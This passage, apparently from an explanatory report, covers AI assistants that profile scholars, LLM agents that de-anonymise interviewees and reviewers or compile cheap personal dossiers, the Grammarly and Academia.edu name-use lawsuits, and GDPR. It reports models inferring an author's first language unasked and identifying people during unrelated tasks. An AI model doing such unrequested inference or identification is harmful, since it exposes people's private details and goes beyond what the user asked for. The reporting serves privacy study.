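If Duarte's best idea had a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.75 to a colleague's, it would score 0.65. Another idea with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.40 would score 0.70, so she would get that one. The table shows how each step affected the results. Nearest-neighbour similarity is the cosine similarity between a researcher's idea and the closest idea given to anyone else, averaged over all 95 researchers.

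| Method | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Biography and paper titles, one idea | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one idea | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best fit of five ideas | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five ideas, with the penalty | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Generating several ideas and then applying the penalty reduced the similarity between ideas from 0.663 to 0.608 while keeping 99.9% of the fit. A more detailed profile did not make the ideas less alike, which weakens the case for using detailed profiles to make ideas more varied. This doesn't test the basic claim by Ni and colleagues, though, because even the simplest method used some information about each researcher.

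The 99.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because even the simplest method achieved 97% of the highest score. The language model that scored the fit was also instructed that AI researchers should generally score high on ideas from neighbouring subfields. The score does reflect fit to some extent, since in the pilot it fell from 0.765 to 0.594 when the model matched ideas with the wrong researchers. But it may be too coarse to distinguish a good idea for Duarte from a slightly better one.

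A second check supports this doubt. When Xu and colleagues had a larger model, Claude Sonnet, score the same ideas, the two models agreed on the best of the five for only 30.5% of researchers, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The overall results hardly changed, so the reduction in sameness seems fairly reliable, but the choice of idea for each person does not.

None of this shows whether the 95 researchers would have liked their ideas. Xu and colleagues asked 16 experienced AI researchers to compare sets of five ideas from DivAlign with sets from the simplest method. The 16 more often preferred DivAlign's sets for breadth, distinctness and quality. They did not judge how well the ideas suited each researcher, because outsiders can't easily tell.

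Better models may not solve the problem. When Claude Sonnet generated the ideas, nearest-neighbour similarity without the penalty rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may produce more polished ideas on fewer themes. Science more widely also shows signs of narrowing. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists a study of 41.3 million papers that found AI "expands impact but contracts focus", though that result is about AI use in general, not profiles.

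The penalty also has drawbacks for individuals. It works only if one service advises many researchers and keeps track of what it has offered them. Duarte might receive the second-best idea for her because a colleague had already received something similar, and unless the service told her, she would assume the idea was the best it had found.

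## What else can scholarly writing reveal about its author?

An assistant that helps Ines Duarte find papers on floods has to estimate what she knows. It can also use her writing for two things the task doesn't require. The first is attribute inference, which means working out a personal characteristic that the text doesn't state, such as the author's first language or location. The second is going beyond the text to find out who wrote an anonymous text or to collect more facts about a named author.

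Re-identification means attaching a name to a text or record from which someone had removed it. It is a risk for Duarte's anonymous writing, such as a peer review or an interview, because anyone trying to identify her can compare the anonymous text with the papers that carry her name.

### Guessing personal characteristics

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) credits Staab and colleagues (2023) with showing that language models can infer traits such as location, gender and political leaning from ordinary text. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a short post is enough. The writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", mentions a clothing size and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can infer from these details that the writer is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, where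 hook turns are common.

Later work has moved from inferring single traits to inferring whole profiles and identities. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, agree with Staab and colleagues that the models don't necessarily find anything a skilled investigator would miss, but the models make the search much cheaper.

Most of these tests used posts from forums and social media, where people write alone and mention their daily lives. Duarte doesn't describe her commute in a paper on runoff, and a guess based on the paper's wording might be right about a co-author rather than her. Results from forum posts therefore probably overstate what a model could infer about any one author from the prose of a journal article.

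But a paper often makes guessing unnecessary. The first page names Duarte's university, which shows roughly where she lives, and her publication dates suggest how far along she is in her career. The most personal details tend to be outside the main text, in a dedication, an acknowledgment of a partner, or the statement some social scientists include about their own background. A study measuring what the prose adds would need authors who had confirmed their own characteristics, and would have to compare guesses from full papers with guesses from names and affiliations alone.

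Some personal attributes are also hard to separate from scholarship, such as the ethical and political commitments that MyScholarQA's prompt asks for.

### An unrequested guess about first language

While checking profiles from their test data, Balepur and colleagues found one that described the phrasing in some papers as awkward, "suggesting a potential non-native English writing background". The prompt called only for a description of writing style, but the model also guessed at the reason for it.

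The user was simulated but the papers were real, so the sentence was a guess about real people's writing. Balepur and colleagues call it an example of harmful stereotyping and report that none of their human participants received one like it. Their single example shows that a capable model can make such a guess, but they don't report how often this happens.

An assistant that made this guess about Duarte could be wrong, since the awkward sentences might have come from a co-author or a rushed deadline. It might then simplify its vocabulary or start correcting her English, and she might find this insulting without knowing why it had happened. If other people could see the profile, they might also believe the guess because it cites her papers, even though the papers show only that the sentences were awkward, not why.

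A correct guess can also do harm. Duarte may have chosen not to mention her first language, which can suggest her nationality or ethnicity. A potential employer who read the profile might take a remark about her first language as a judgement of her ability, and an assistant might explain hydrology more simply to her because it treated fluency in English as knowledge of the subject. Inferring some characteristics of this kind also creates legal duties for whoever does it. The assistant gains little from the guess, since Duarte can ask for simpler English if she wants it.

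In MyScholarQA, Duarte could at least turn off the sentence. An embedding could reflect the same patterns in her writing without showing her a statement she could object to.

### How a research topic can identify someone

A detail that many people share can help to identify one of them when combined with other details. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. According to *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), descriptions of research projects also act as quasi-identifiers because they contain specialised terms, unusual problems and distinctive contributions.

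An invented calculation for Duarte shows how quickly the possibilities narrow. Suppose there are 20,000 other hydrologists, of whom 1 in 20 use Bayesian statistics, 1 in 50 study small mountain catchments and 1 in 100 have contributed to a paper on insurance. If these traits are independent, the expected number who share all three is

20,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.2

So Duarte is probably the only person who fits. The traits may go together, though. For example, hydrologists who study small catchments might be especially likely to use Bayesian statistics, which would raise the number of matches. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, only about two others would fit.

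Published papers link research topics and methods to named authors, and search engines make those links easy to find. Someone who has never heard of Duarte could find her name from a description of her project. A person's hobbies might be as distinctive as their research, but no public catalogue lists everyone's hobbies beside their names.

Public lists of papers can identify even people who have barely published. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who announces a first accepted paper on social media and hides all personal details. Another post suggests which city the student's campus is in. The conference's public list of accepted papers, which includes affiliations and author order, could then be enough to reveal the student's name.

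Co-authorship makes an anonymous writer somewhat harder to identify, because finding the right paper may produce six names instead of one. It helps less when the anonymous text mentions the writer's role, and it doesn't help with a doctoral thesis, which has one author.

### Scientists in redacted interviews

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with 125 scientists about how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but the interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from initial idea to final output, so many of the interviews still contained the kind of detail that identifies a researcher.

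In a study released in February 2026, Lermen and colleagues gave profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research to an AI agent with web access. The agent gave names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The team judged nine of the names correct, for a precision of 82% (9 of 11) and a recall of 27% (9 of 33).

The nine are about 7% of all 125 scientists, but the agent tried to find only the 33, so that figure doesn't measure how many of the others it could have found.

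Lermen and colleagues are uncertain about the true success rate because they had no list of the scientists' names. They checked the matches by hand and rejected two because the interviews partly contradicted the academic profiles. A match can look convincing and still be wrong, especially in a field where several people work on similar problems. Even if every judgement was right, 11 names is such a small sample that the results would be compatible with a long-run precision of anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

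In January 2026, Li also linked six of 24 interviews from the same collection to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people whose identities were known. They removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of which consisted of academics, it identified between 25% and 52%. These people had not tried hard to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most anonymous writers.

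The papers were already public, so the harm comes from connecting them with the interviews. Li reports that some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills, and that others criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. A wrong match could be worse for the person named. If someone attributed another hydrologist's complaints about a colleague to Duarte, she would have to deny remarks she had never made, if she knew about the accusation at all.

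Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. That advice is hard to follow when the interviewer asks about a research project. Duarte could leave out her name and university, but a description of her work without the catchments, statistics or floods would be of little use. She also couldn't know which details a later paper would make identifying.

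### When nobody asks for a name

An assistant may also identify someone while doing an ordinary task. Ko and colleagues built a test in which each case paired an anonymised source with a second source that had overlapping clues about the same person. In one set of 20 cases, the user asked for a harmless analysis and did not ask who the person was, but Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16. When explicitly asked to identify someone, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 out of 20 cases.

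These numbers don't measure how often it would happen in normal use, because the team designed every case to contain a match and supplied both sources. The models are also about a year old. But the situation is realistic. Duarte might ask an assistant to summarise anonymous interviews with flood officials and compare them with public reports. If the assistant pointed out that one interviewee was probably the head of a particular agency, she would learn something she had promised not to find out.

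General-purpose agents can also do this kind of matching about as well as specialised methods. Ko and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with anonymous film ratings, which involved finding one person's record among 1,000. Given only two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method that experts designed for the task. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, so the result depends on the model.

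### Anonymous peer review

Many conferences and some journals hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation doesn't affect the decision. If an AI assistant can identify a scientist from a short description, it should be easier to identify one from a full manuscript. A submission usually describes a project in much more detail than an interview does, and authors often cite their own earlier work in the reference list.

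Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues tested anonymous submissions, but one of the interviews presents a similar case. The scientist's main project still seemed to be under review, so there was no published paper to find. The search still found earlier papers by largely the same group, with methods and contributions that closely matched the interview. Li did not count this as a success because nothing confirmed the match.

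Identifying only an author's laboratory would be enough to undermine anonymous review. A reviewer who learns that a paper probably comes from a famous laboratory may judge it differently, even without knowing which member wrote it. A wrong guess could also influence the reviewer, and the authors would have no chance to correct it. Some authors make guessing unnecessary by posting the manuscript online under their names before the review is finished.

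Reviewers usually expect anonymity too. Their reports are shorter than papers and contain less about their own research, so they are harder to match to a name. But conferences choose reviewers whose papers resemble the submission, so there are few plausible candidates, and Lermen and colleagues point out that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls. If Duarte wrote a critical review of a paper on Bayesian flood models, its authors could probably list most of the likely reviewers from memory. An assistant might help them guess which one wrote it, perhaps wrongly, and they might hold the review against that person for years.

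### From a name to a dossier

Once a system knows an author's name, it can collect facts that are not in the papers. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that starts with very little personal information, typically a full name and affiliation from Google Scholar or the peer-review website OpenReview. They report that it built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in less than ten minutes, for under $3 each. Universities contribute to this by publishing news about prizes, scholarships and events. Each item is harmless and may be useful to the person it describes, but together they can reveal much more than anyone intended.

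In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared a more thorough agent with professional investigators. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online, including some that charge for access. The volunteers had agreed to be investigated, and the questions covered their families, relationships and locations. In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, Antipov (2026) reports that three private investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven people.

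| Investigator | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the professionals at about one eighteenth of the cost. With the larger budget, it did considerably better and answered 15 questions that none of the three had managed. The investigators could use their normal databases and AI tools, but they could not interview witnesses or visit places as they might in a real case. Seven people are also too few to estimate the difference precisely.

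The team also produced full dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words, and the 89 people who read theirs and completed a questionnaire rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Some dossiers contained a home address, evidence of an affair or a relative the volunteer had not publicised. About 27% of the readers thought the information could do serious harm. People with more to hide may have been less willing to volunteer, so the share may be higher in the general population.

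These dossiers used social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, so the results don't show how much anyone could learn from papers alone. But papers can contribute. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a volunteer who planted false details online to mislead the agent, including thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent spent about 5% more of its budget checking on the girlfriend, and noted in the finished dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring information. This was a trial with one person, but it suggests that an agent may read a paper's acknowledgements as closely as its abstract.

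### Mistakes in a mostly accurate dossier

Nearly 97% of the readers found at least one error in their dossier, Antipov reports. A closer check of the dossiers of 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. These figures are consistent because a long dossier contains so many statements. If each of 100 statements had an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be

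1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

So a dossier that is almost entirely accurate can still be very likely to contain a mistake. The agent comically mistook a Facebook page for a family's cat for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin a career, as 爱范儿 reports. That accusation would be especially damaging to a researcher, and a reader who had already confirmed twenty other statements in the dossier might well believe it.

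Errors about identity can be larger. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on named scholars to document the effects of their research. If it starts from the wrong profile page, the error spreads to the publications, grants and achievements it collects. An agent that confused Duarte with another I. Duarte could attribute the other woman's papers, address and family to her.

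### Why cost changes who is worth profiling

Information about most people has long been scattered across websites, and hardly anyone would spend days collecting it without a strong reason. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. It never depended on the information being secret, so it disappears when the search takes little effort.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, that would cost $2,160, against about $100 for the agent. For a department of 200 researchers, the total would fall from $432,000 to about $20,000. Many companies and some individuals could afford $20,000, but spending $432,000 makes sense only for someone with an unusual interest in the department.

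More generally, profiling someone pays when

chance that the profile is useful × value if it is useful > cost of the profile

A profile of a famous scientist might be valuable enough to justify hiring an investigator. Duarte is less well known. A recruiter might see a 5% chance that a profile of her would lead to a $4,000 benefit. The expected benefit would be $200, so the recruiter would not pay $2,160 for the profile but might pay $100. If the same calculation holds for every hydrologist, it makes sense to profile all of them, even without a particular interest in any one.

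Chen and colleagues list recruitment, harassment and targeted fraud among the likely motives, along with adding outside data to the profiles of an online platform's users. The last is the closest to what a literature assistant does when it looks up Duarte's papers as she signs in. Once it has her name and university, it could stop at her publications or go on to collect facts about her family, and at these prices cost would do little to prevent that.

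## What has happened when companies used scholars' names and papers without asking?

Two companies have faced class-action lawsuits for using people's names, including scholars' names, to sell subscriptions. Grammarly, a writing assistant, attached the names of academics, journalists and novelists to AI-written advice. Academia.edu, a website where scholars share papers, allegedly put a professor's name in its advertisements. Universities also use AI to describe their own researchers in public directories, which raises similar questions about consent but draws less attention.

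### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025, Grammarly gave its paying customers a feature called Expert Review. The journalist Julia Angwin later filed a lawsuit over it, and her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what customers saw. When they uploaded a draft, Grammarly said it was "finding experts to review your piece". It then said it was applying ideas from a particular person, summarised that person's career and put the name next to short comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, with a button to insert an example into the draft.

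Grammarly's AI tool used the identities of experts ranging from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to little-known academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), and the company does not appear to have asked any of them. Literary Hub's *Grammarly pulled its weird AI feature impersonating writers without permission* mentions two who had died, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the historian David Abulafia, whose inclusion Vanessa Heggie of the University of Birmingham condemned on LinkedIn. Many British and American universities subscribe to Grammarly and direct students to it.

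Angwin alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work and drew conclusions about the advice she would give. Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, said instead that the feature took publicly available information from other companies' language models. If so, it may have relied on what those models had learned about each writer in training. Either way, the feature used inferences about one person to serve another. If Grammarly had included Ines Duarte, the invented hydrologist, a student could have received comments under Duarte's name on a flood essay without her knowing what they were.

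Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* notes that Wired reported on the feature on 4 March 2026. Journalists at The Verge soon found their colleagues' names in it. Casey Newton found his own, and Angwin learned about hers from his Platformer article, *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Superhuman first set up an opt-out email address, according to Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), a class blog that summarises The Verge's reporting. The address could not help Abulafia or anyone who didn't know that Grammarly was using their name. The company switched the feature off on 11 March. Angwin sued the same day, though Mehrotra says the company had announced the withdrawal before she filed.

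### The company's defence

Mehrotra first defended the suggestions by saying that they drew on public information and were "inspired by" published work. The company also hoped users would go on to explore the scholarship. Newton found a disclaimer that the names did not indicate "any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement", but it was a few hundred words down a support page, while the names appeared beside the user's sentences.

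Mehrotra apologised and accepted the experts' criticism that the feature had misrepresented their voices, but he told Times Higher Education that the legal claims were without merit. He also said the company was working on a better way to include experts. He has since suggested a version in which experts agree to take part and train AI agents to represent them commercially.

PR Daily's *Grammarly CEO defends tool that cloned journalists in podcast interview* reports that Mehrotra defended the idea about two weeks after the withdrawal, in an interview with Nilay Patel, whose name the feature had also used. Patel asked three times how much the company should pay him for using his name. According to *Sloppelgängers*, Mehrotra replied that people whose work is used should be attributed. But Patel had not written the advice, so adding his name credited him with someone else's words, much as fake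 journals have done to professors. Attribution would have been a good answer if he had complained about an uncredited quotation.

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, rejected the "inspired by" defence. He told Times Higher Education that using scholars' names "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". Kaag is not opposed to scholarly chatbots, and spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for one made by Rebind, a company that pays for commentary under contract and uses it word for word. Recording commentary takes far more work than generating it from published writing, but the scholar knows which comments the chatbot can use.

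### Legal claims over a name

Angwin's main claims rest on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. This right is separate from copyright, so she doesn't need to show that Grammarly copied any of her sentences. By her account, California's common law requires her to show that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that she suffered an injury. A California statute also prohibits knowingly using a person's name in a product, or to sell a product, without prior consent. New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) reports that at least 25 states have similar statutes.

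Angwin also claims unjust enrichment, meaning that the company unfairly kept money it made at her expense. She asks for damages and a court order against further violations. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, which she estimates is at least hundreds of people.

Superhuman can hardly argue that it had permission, so the dispute will probably depend on whether it used the names commercially, whether that use was protected speech, and what harm it caused. An earlier case over a face-swapping app suggests that a company can't get such a claim dismissed early just because it used generative AI. A reality television contestant sued the app's owner for using his likeness. The owner tried to have the claim thrown out using a California law meant to protect free speech from meritless lawsuits, but a federal appeals court refused in December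 2024, as Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) explains. That decision let the case continue without settling who was right, and it doesn't bind the New York court where Angwin filed.

Angwin's case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. In June 2026, Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed no coverage after the original filing, and no ruling or settlement has been widely reported since. Her account of what customers believed and how much Grammarly earned from the names therefore remains an allegation.

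David Fewer, a technology lawyer at the University of Ottawa, says in Logothetis, *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool*, that Canadian law can treat using people's names without asking as misappropriation of personality. He also sees a consumer-protection problem. That depends on the general impression the product creates, so the words "inspired by" might not be enough if users still believed that the named authors had taken part.

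### Academia.edu's terms

Grammarly used people's names without claiming they had agreed, while Academia.edu tried to get permission through its terms of service. In September 2025, it added a clause that gave it very broad rights over the personal information of anyone creating an account. Daily Nous' *What Will Academia.edu Do with Its New Rights to Your Name*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes the clause and describes members cancelling their subscriptions in protest. The company's founder, Richard Price, then announced a narrower version in the comments.

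| | September 2025 clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness, affiliations, citations, publications and more | Profile information, such as name, city, affiliations and interests |
| Permitted use | Any use, including advertising | Display to other account holders, including to promote the site |
| Can the member withdraw permission? | No | Yes |

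The revision removed the most alarming rights, but the company could still use a member's name in promotion. Price said the company had never intended to sell or commercialise anyone's likeness or voice, and that the purpose was to support features such as citation alerts. Two readers replied that the terms he had linked to still contained the old wording. Some members said they had already deleted their accounts. Patrick Lin, a commenter, thought the clause was only the latest of several things to complain about on the site.

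The company's terms also let it use AI to adapt members' work, as long as it did not sell the work to a third party for a profit. One philosopher found that all his papers now had a five-minute podcast introducing them. Members could disable AI-generated material in their settings, but another commenter pointed out that this did not change the company's rights under the terms. A member who posted a paper had therefore agreed to adaptations he might learn about only after they appeared.

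Consent of this kind is weak even when the member clicks a button. Several months after the change, one reader called it "coercion" that he couldn't open his own account without accepting the new terms. If Duarte had kept her papers on the site for ten years, she would have lost much more by refusing than someone who had just joined.

### Judge v. Academia

A professor named Judge sued Academia.edu in California over its "Mentions" service, which tells scholars who has mentioned their work. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230*, the company advertised the service by emailing members to say that Judge had mentioned them. Members who clicked through learned that several papers, including one of Judge's, had mentioned them, and that they could "Try Premium for $1" to see the details. People who visited Judge's profile allegedly saw similar advertisements.

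The statement that Judge had cited someone was presumably true, unlike the comments in Expert Review. Goldman, a law professor, compares the advertisements to Facebook's "sponsored stories", which turned true statements about users, such as that one had bought something, into paid advertisements. The truth of the statement does not resolve Judge's complaint, which is that the company used his name to sell something.

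On 7 May 2026, a federal court rejected the company's attempts to move the case to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The company argued that Judge had accepted its terms when he imported his Google contacts in 2015 and when he logged in through Google in 2022, but it could give only its "best estimation" of what the 2022 screen looked like. It also argued that he must have agreed because he had viewed the site tens of thousands of times and opened thousands of emails that linked to its terms. The court found that none of this amounted to clear agreement.

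The company also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for content their users post. The court rejected this defence too, because the company had put Judge's name and citation into its own advertisement. The court compared the advertisement to a commercial endorsement he had not agreed to give.

After Judge sued, the company changed its terms to require arbitration and to allow it to use members' names in advertising. The court cancelled these changes for potential class members, partly because the new terms could have wiped out claims without making that clear. Goldman doesn't date the change, so it may not be the one that philosophers protested in September 2025.

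The court did not decide whether the company had violated anyone's right of publicity. But its ruling suggests that a website can't safely assume consent from a link at the bottom of a page, even when the user is enthusiastic.

### Expert directories

Name and likeness laws apply most clearly when a company shows someone's name to customers. If an assistant uses Duarte's papers to adapt its answers to her and nobody else sees her profile, those laws would probably give her little protection, although data protection law may still impose duties on the company. A business that sells access to profiles is closer to the cases above. The website Spokeo collected personal information and used partly hidden profiles of real people to advertise subscriptions. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc*, the federal judge William Orrick (2022) refused to dismiss a claim that this violated those people's rights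 of publicity, but noted that other trial courts had disagreed about such claims.

Universities usually profile researchers for less commercial reasons. Many use commercial systems such as Pure, Symplectic Elements and Converis, which connect publication records to staff profiles, projects and reporting. Language models can also interpret the publications.

*Westlake Scholar* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, has run since April 2026. A user can describe a research interest and ask for potential collaborators. The system retrieves papers linked to the university's scholars and tells the model to recommend people only on the evidence of those papers, and to name the papers. If Westlake employed Duarte, a user who asked about flood insurance might get her name because of her one paper on the subject, but could at least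 see that the recommendation was based on that paper.

The system also writes a chronology of each scholar's research. It divides their papers into five-year periods, checks publication details against two public databases, and uses a language model to summarise each period from titles and abstracts. Each summary is 120 to 220 characters long and has three to five tags. This format shows changes of direction better than a single undated profile. Duarte's abandoned thesis method would appear in the period when she used it, not mixed in with her current work. But such a short summary could hardly show what she contributed to each paper.

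An administrator must approve a chronology before the public can see it, and can also reject or archive it. Readers can open the papers behind each summary. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the software has no controls for scholars to consent, correct an entry or opt out. Until it has them, they advise universities to notify scholars and offer them ways to correct, suppress or appeal against what the system publishes. They don't say whether Westlake has done this, and they leave evaluating scholars' responses for later.

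Administrative review can catch a paper with the wrong date, but it is a poor substitute for asking the researcher. A librarian could compare Duarte's summary with the abstracts and reasonably approve it without knowing that she had abandoned a method. Duarte is also less free to leave than a member of Academia.edu, because her employer is profiling her.

### Does publishing a paper amount to consent?

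Authors publish to be read, cited and found. Libraries and search engines have never asked permission for each entry, and a catalogue of only willing authors would be much less useful. Critics don't need an author's consent to summarise or attack a book. A writing teacher may tell a student that Orwell would have cut a sentence, and nobody thinks the teacher needs approval from Orwell's estate. If software does the same things faster, speed alone doesn't seem to create a duty to ask.

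The opposing view draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that people share information in particular settings, each with its own expectations about where the information may go. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. To judge a new use, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is sent. Publishing something changes these expectations without removing all of them. Under the theory, a new use may also be justified if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did.

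It is hard to decide what scholars expected. When Duarte published her first paper, she could not have expected anything in particular of language models. The theory helps her explain why a new use feels wrong, but other hydrologists may have different expectations, and the theory provides no simple way to settle the disagreement. The argument from publication gives a clear answer, but it equates reading a paper with making claims about its author and speaking in the author's name.

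The two arguments lead to largely the same conclusion about expert search. If a flood agency needs someone who understands small catchments and finds Duarte through her papers, that is close to why she published them. Requiring her prior consent would protect her from very little. But if a directory lists her as an insurance expert, a claim she never published, she should be able to correct it. Notifying researchers and giving them an easy way to fix mistakes seems more useful here than a consent form.

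Whether personal assistance is acceptable depends more on who starts it. Duarte plainly accepts the use when she uploads her own papers. When a service looks them up as she signs in, it still uses public information for her benefit, so the argument that publication permits this use is fairly strong. But she might reasonably expect the service to use the papers to answer her question, not to keep a permanent record of her opinions or put her name in advertisements to her colleagues. Since she is already using the service, it could ask for her permission.

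Publication is least adequate as a substitute for consent when a company imitates the author. Readers normally assume that an author chose the words under their name, but with Expert Review that assumption was false. Angwin said its edits "were making the sentences worse, more complex". She is suing the company, so she isn't a neutral judge of the edits, but she knows best whether she would have suggested them. Mayur Joshi, who studies information systems at the University of Ottawa, argues in the piece by Logothetis that published texts record expression but not the judgement that produced it. Even an accurate imitation of Duarte's style could therefore give advice she would reject.

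Clear labels make imitation less misleading. Feng and colleagues' collaborator-finding system labels its imitations "simulated expert", which is much more careful than putting a disclaimer on a support page. A user who privately rehearses a conversation with a simulated professor also does less harm to the professor's reputation than a company that sells advice under the professor's name. Still, the user may form a lasting opinion of a real person from answers that person never gave. Kaag's arrangement avoids this because the words are his own.

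Hiring is harder to judge because scholars publish partly to get jobs. A committee that reads Duarte's papers is doing what she hoped, and she probably listed them in her application. Under contextual integrity, she has a stronger objection if the committee uses a profile made for finding collaborators. She might never see the profile, which might omit her teaching or include a guess about her first language. Pan and colleagues advise universities to keep the system's summaries and rankings of experts out of personnel decisions. This is sensible but will be hard to enforce if the committee can open the directory in a browser.

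### Harms so far

The best-documented harm is that people lost control over how their names were used. Grammarly displayed real people's names beside advice they had not given, and Mehrotra accepted their criticism that it had misrepresented them. This harmed them even if no customer acted on the advice. The scale of the harm is much less certain. Mehrotra says the feature had "very little usage", while Angwin alleges that the company earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included it.

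Damage to reputation is mostly a fear so far. Angwin warns that a user who received a bad grade after following the advice might blame her, but her complaint doesn't identify anyone who has blamed her. The philosophers who objected to Academia.edu's terms were likewise reacting to what the company could do with their voices and photographs, and Daily Nous doesn't report that the company had used either in an advertisement. Judge's case does concern something the company allegedly did with his name, but the court has not decided whether it was unlawful.

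The danger in hiring is also unproven. Pan and colleagues warn against using their system in personnel decisions but describe no case of anyone doing so. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that directories are harmless, since people can object only to profiles they know about. Angwin, an investigative journalist who specialises in privacy, discovered her name in Expert Review only after it had run for about seven months. A job candidate rejected because of an inaccurate profile would be much less likely to find out.

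## What does data protection law require?

Data protection law covers even profiles that no outsider sees, whereas claims over names and likenesses depend on a company using someone's name commercially. EU law often lets a company infer a researcher's expertise from published papers without asking first, but the company needs a legal basis, must inform the researcher, and must let them see and dispute the profile. California law largely exempts the papers but treats inferences about a person's abilities as personal information. Neither law helps much when a profile misstates a researcher's expertise in a way that looks harmless.

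### Profiling and public papers

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, preferences or interests. The definition doesn't mention expertise, but the aspects it names are only examples, and an estimate of how well Ines Duarte knows Bayesian statistics clearly evaluates her. A plain list of her papers is also personal data, though compiling it probably isn't profiling.

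The GDPR regulates profiling without banning it. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For an online assistant, the controller is normally the company that runs it.

Data protection law still applies to personal data in a published paper. Article 14 of the GDPR requires controllers to tell people whether their data came from publicly accessible sources, which would be pointless if public data were exempt.

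The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. Suppose Duarte works in the EU and an American company with no European office profiles her for American customers. The company doesn't offer her services, so the GDPR would apply only if analysing her papers counts as monitoring her behaviour, which is debatable.

### From exam answers to papers

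The most useful judgment on expertise is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked the institute that set it for all his personal data. The institute withheld his exam script, and Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed that the script wasn't personal data. The Court ruled that it was. It was interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the two laws define personal data in nearly the same way.

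The Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's exam answers met all three tests because they reflected his knowledge and competence, the institute collected them to evaluate his abilities, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession. The examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, for the same reasons.

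Duarte's papers also reflect her knowledge, mixed with her co-authors', but a journal publishes them to inform readers about floods, not to test her. The Court drew a similar distinction between an exam, which establishes how one person performs, and a representative survey, which gathers information independent of the people who answer. A table of river levels in Duarte's paper is more like the survey.

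An assistant that collects a researcher's paper to estimate what she knows uses it much as an examiner uses an exam script. The reasoning in *Nowak* therefore applies well to papers used for profiling, but less clearly to every sentence of a paper stored in a library database. This is an argument by analogy, since the case did not involve published work.

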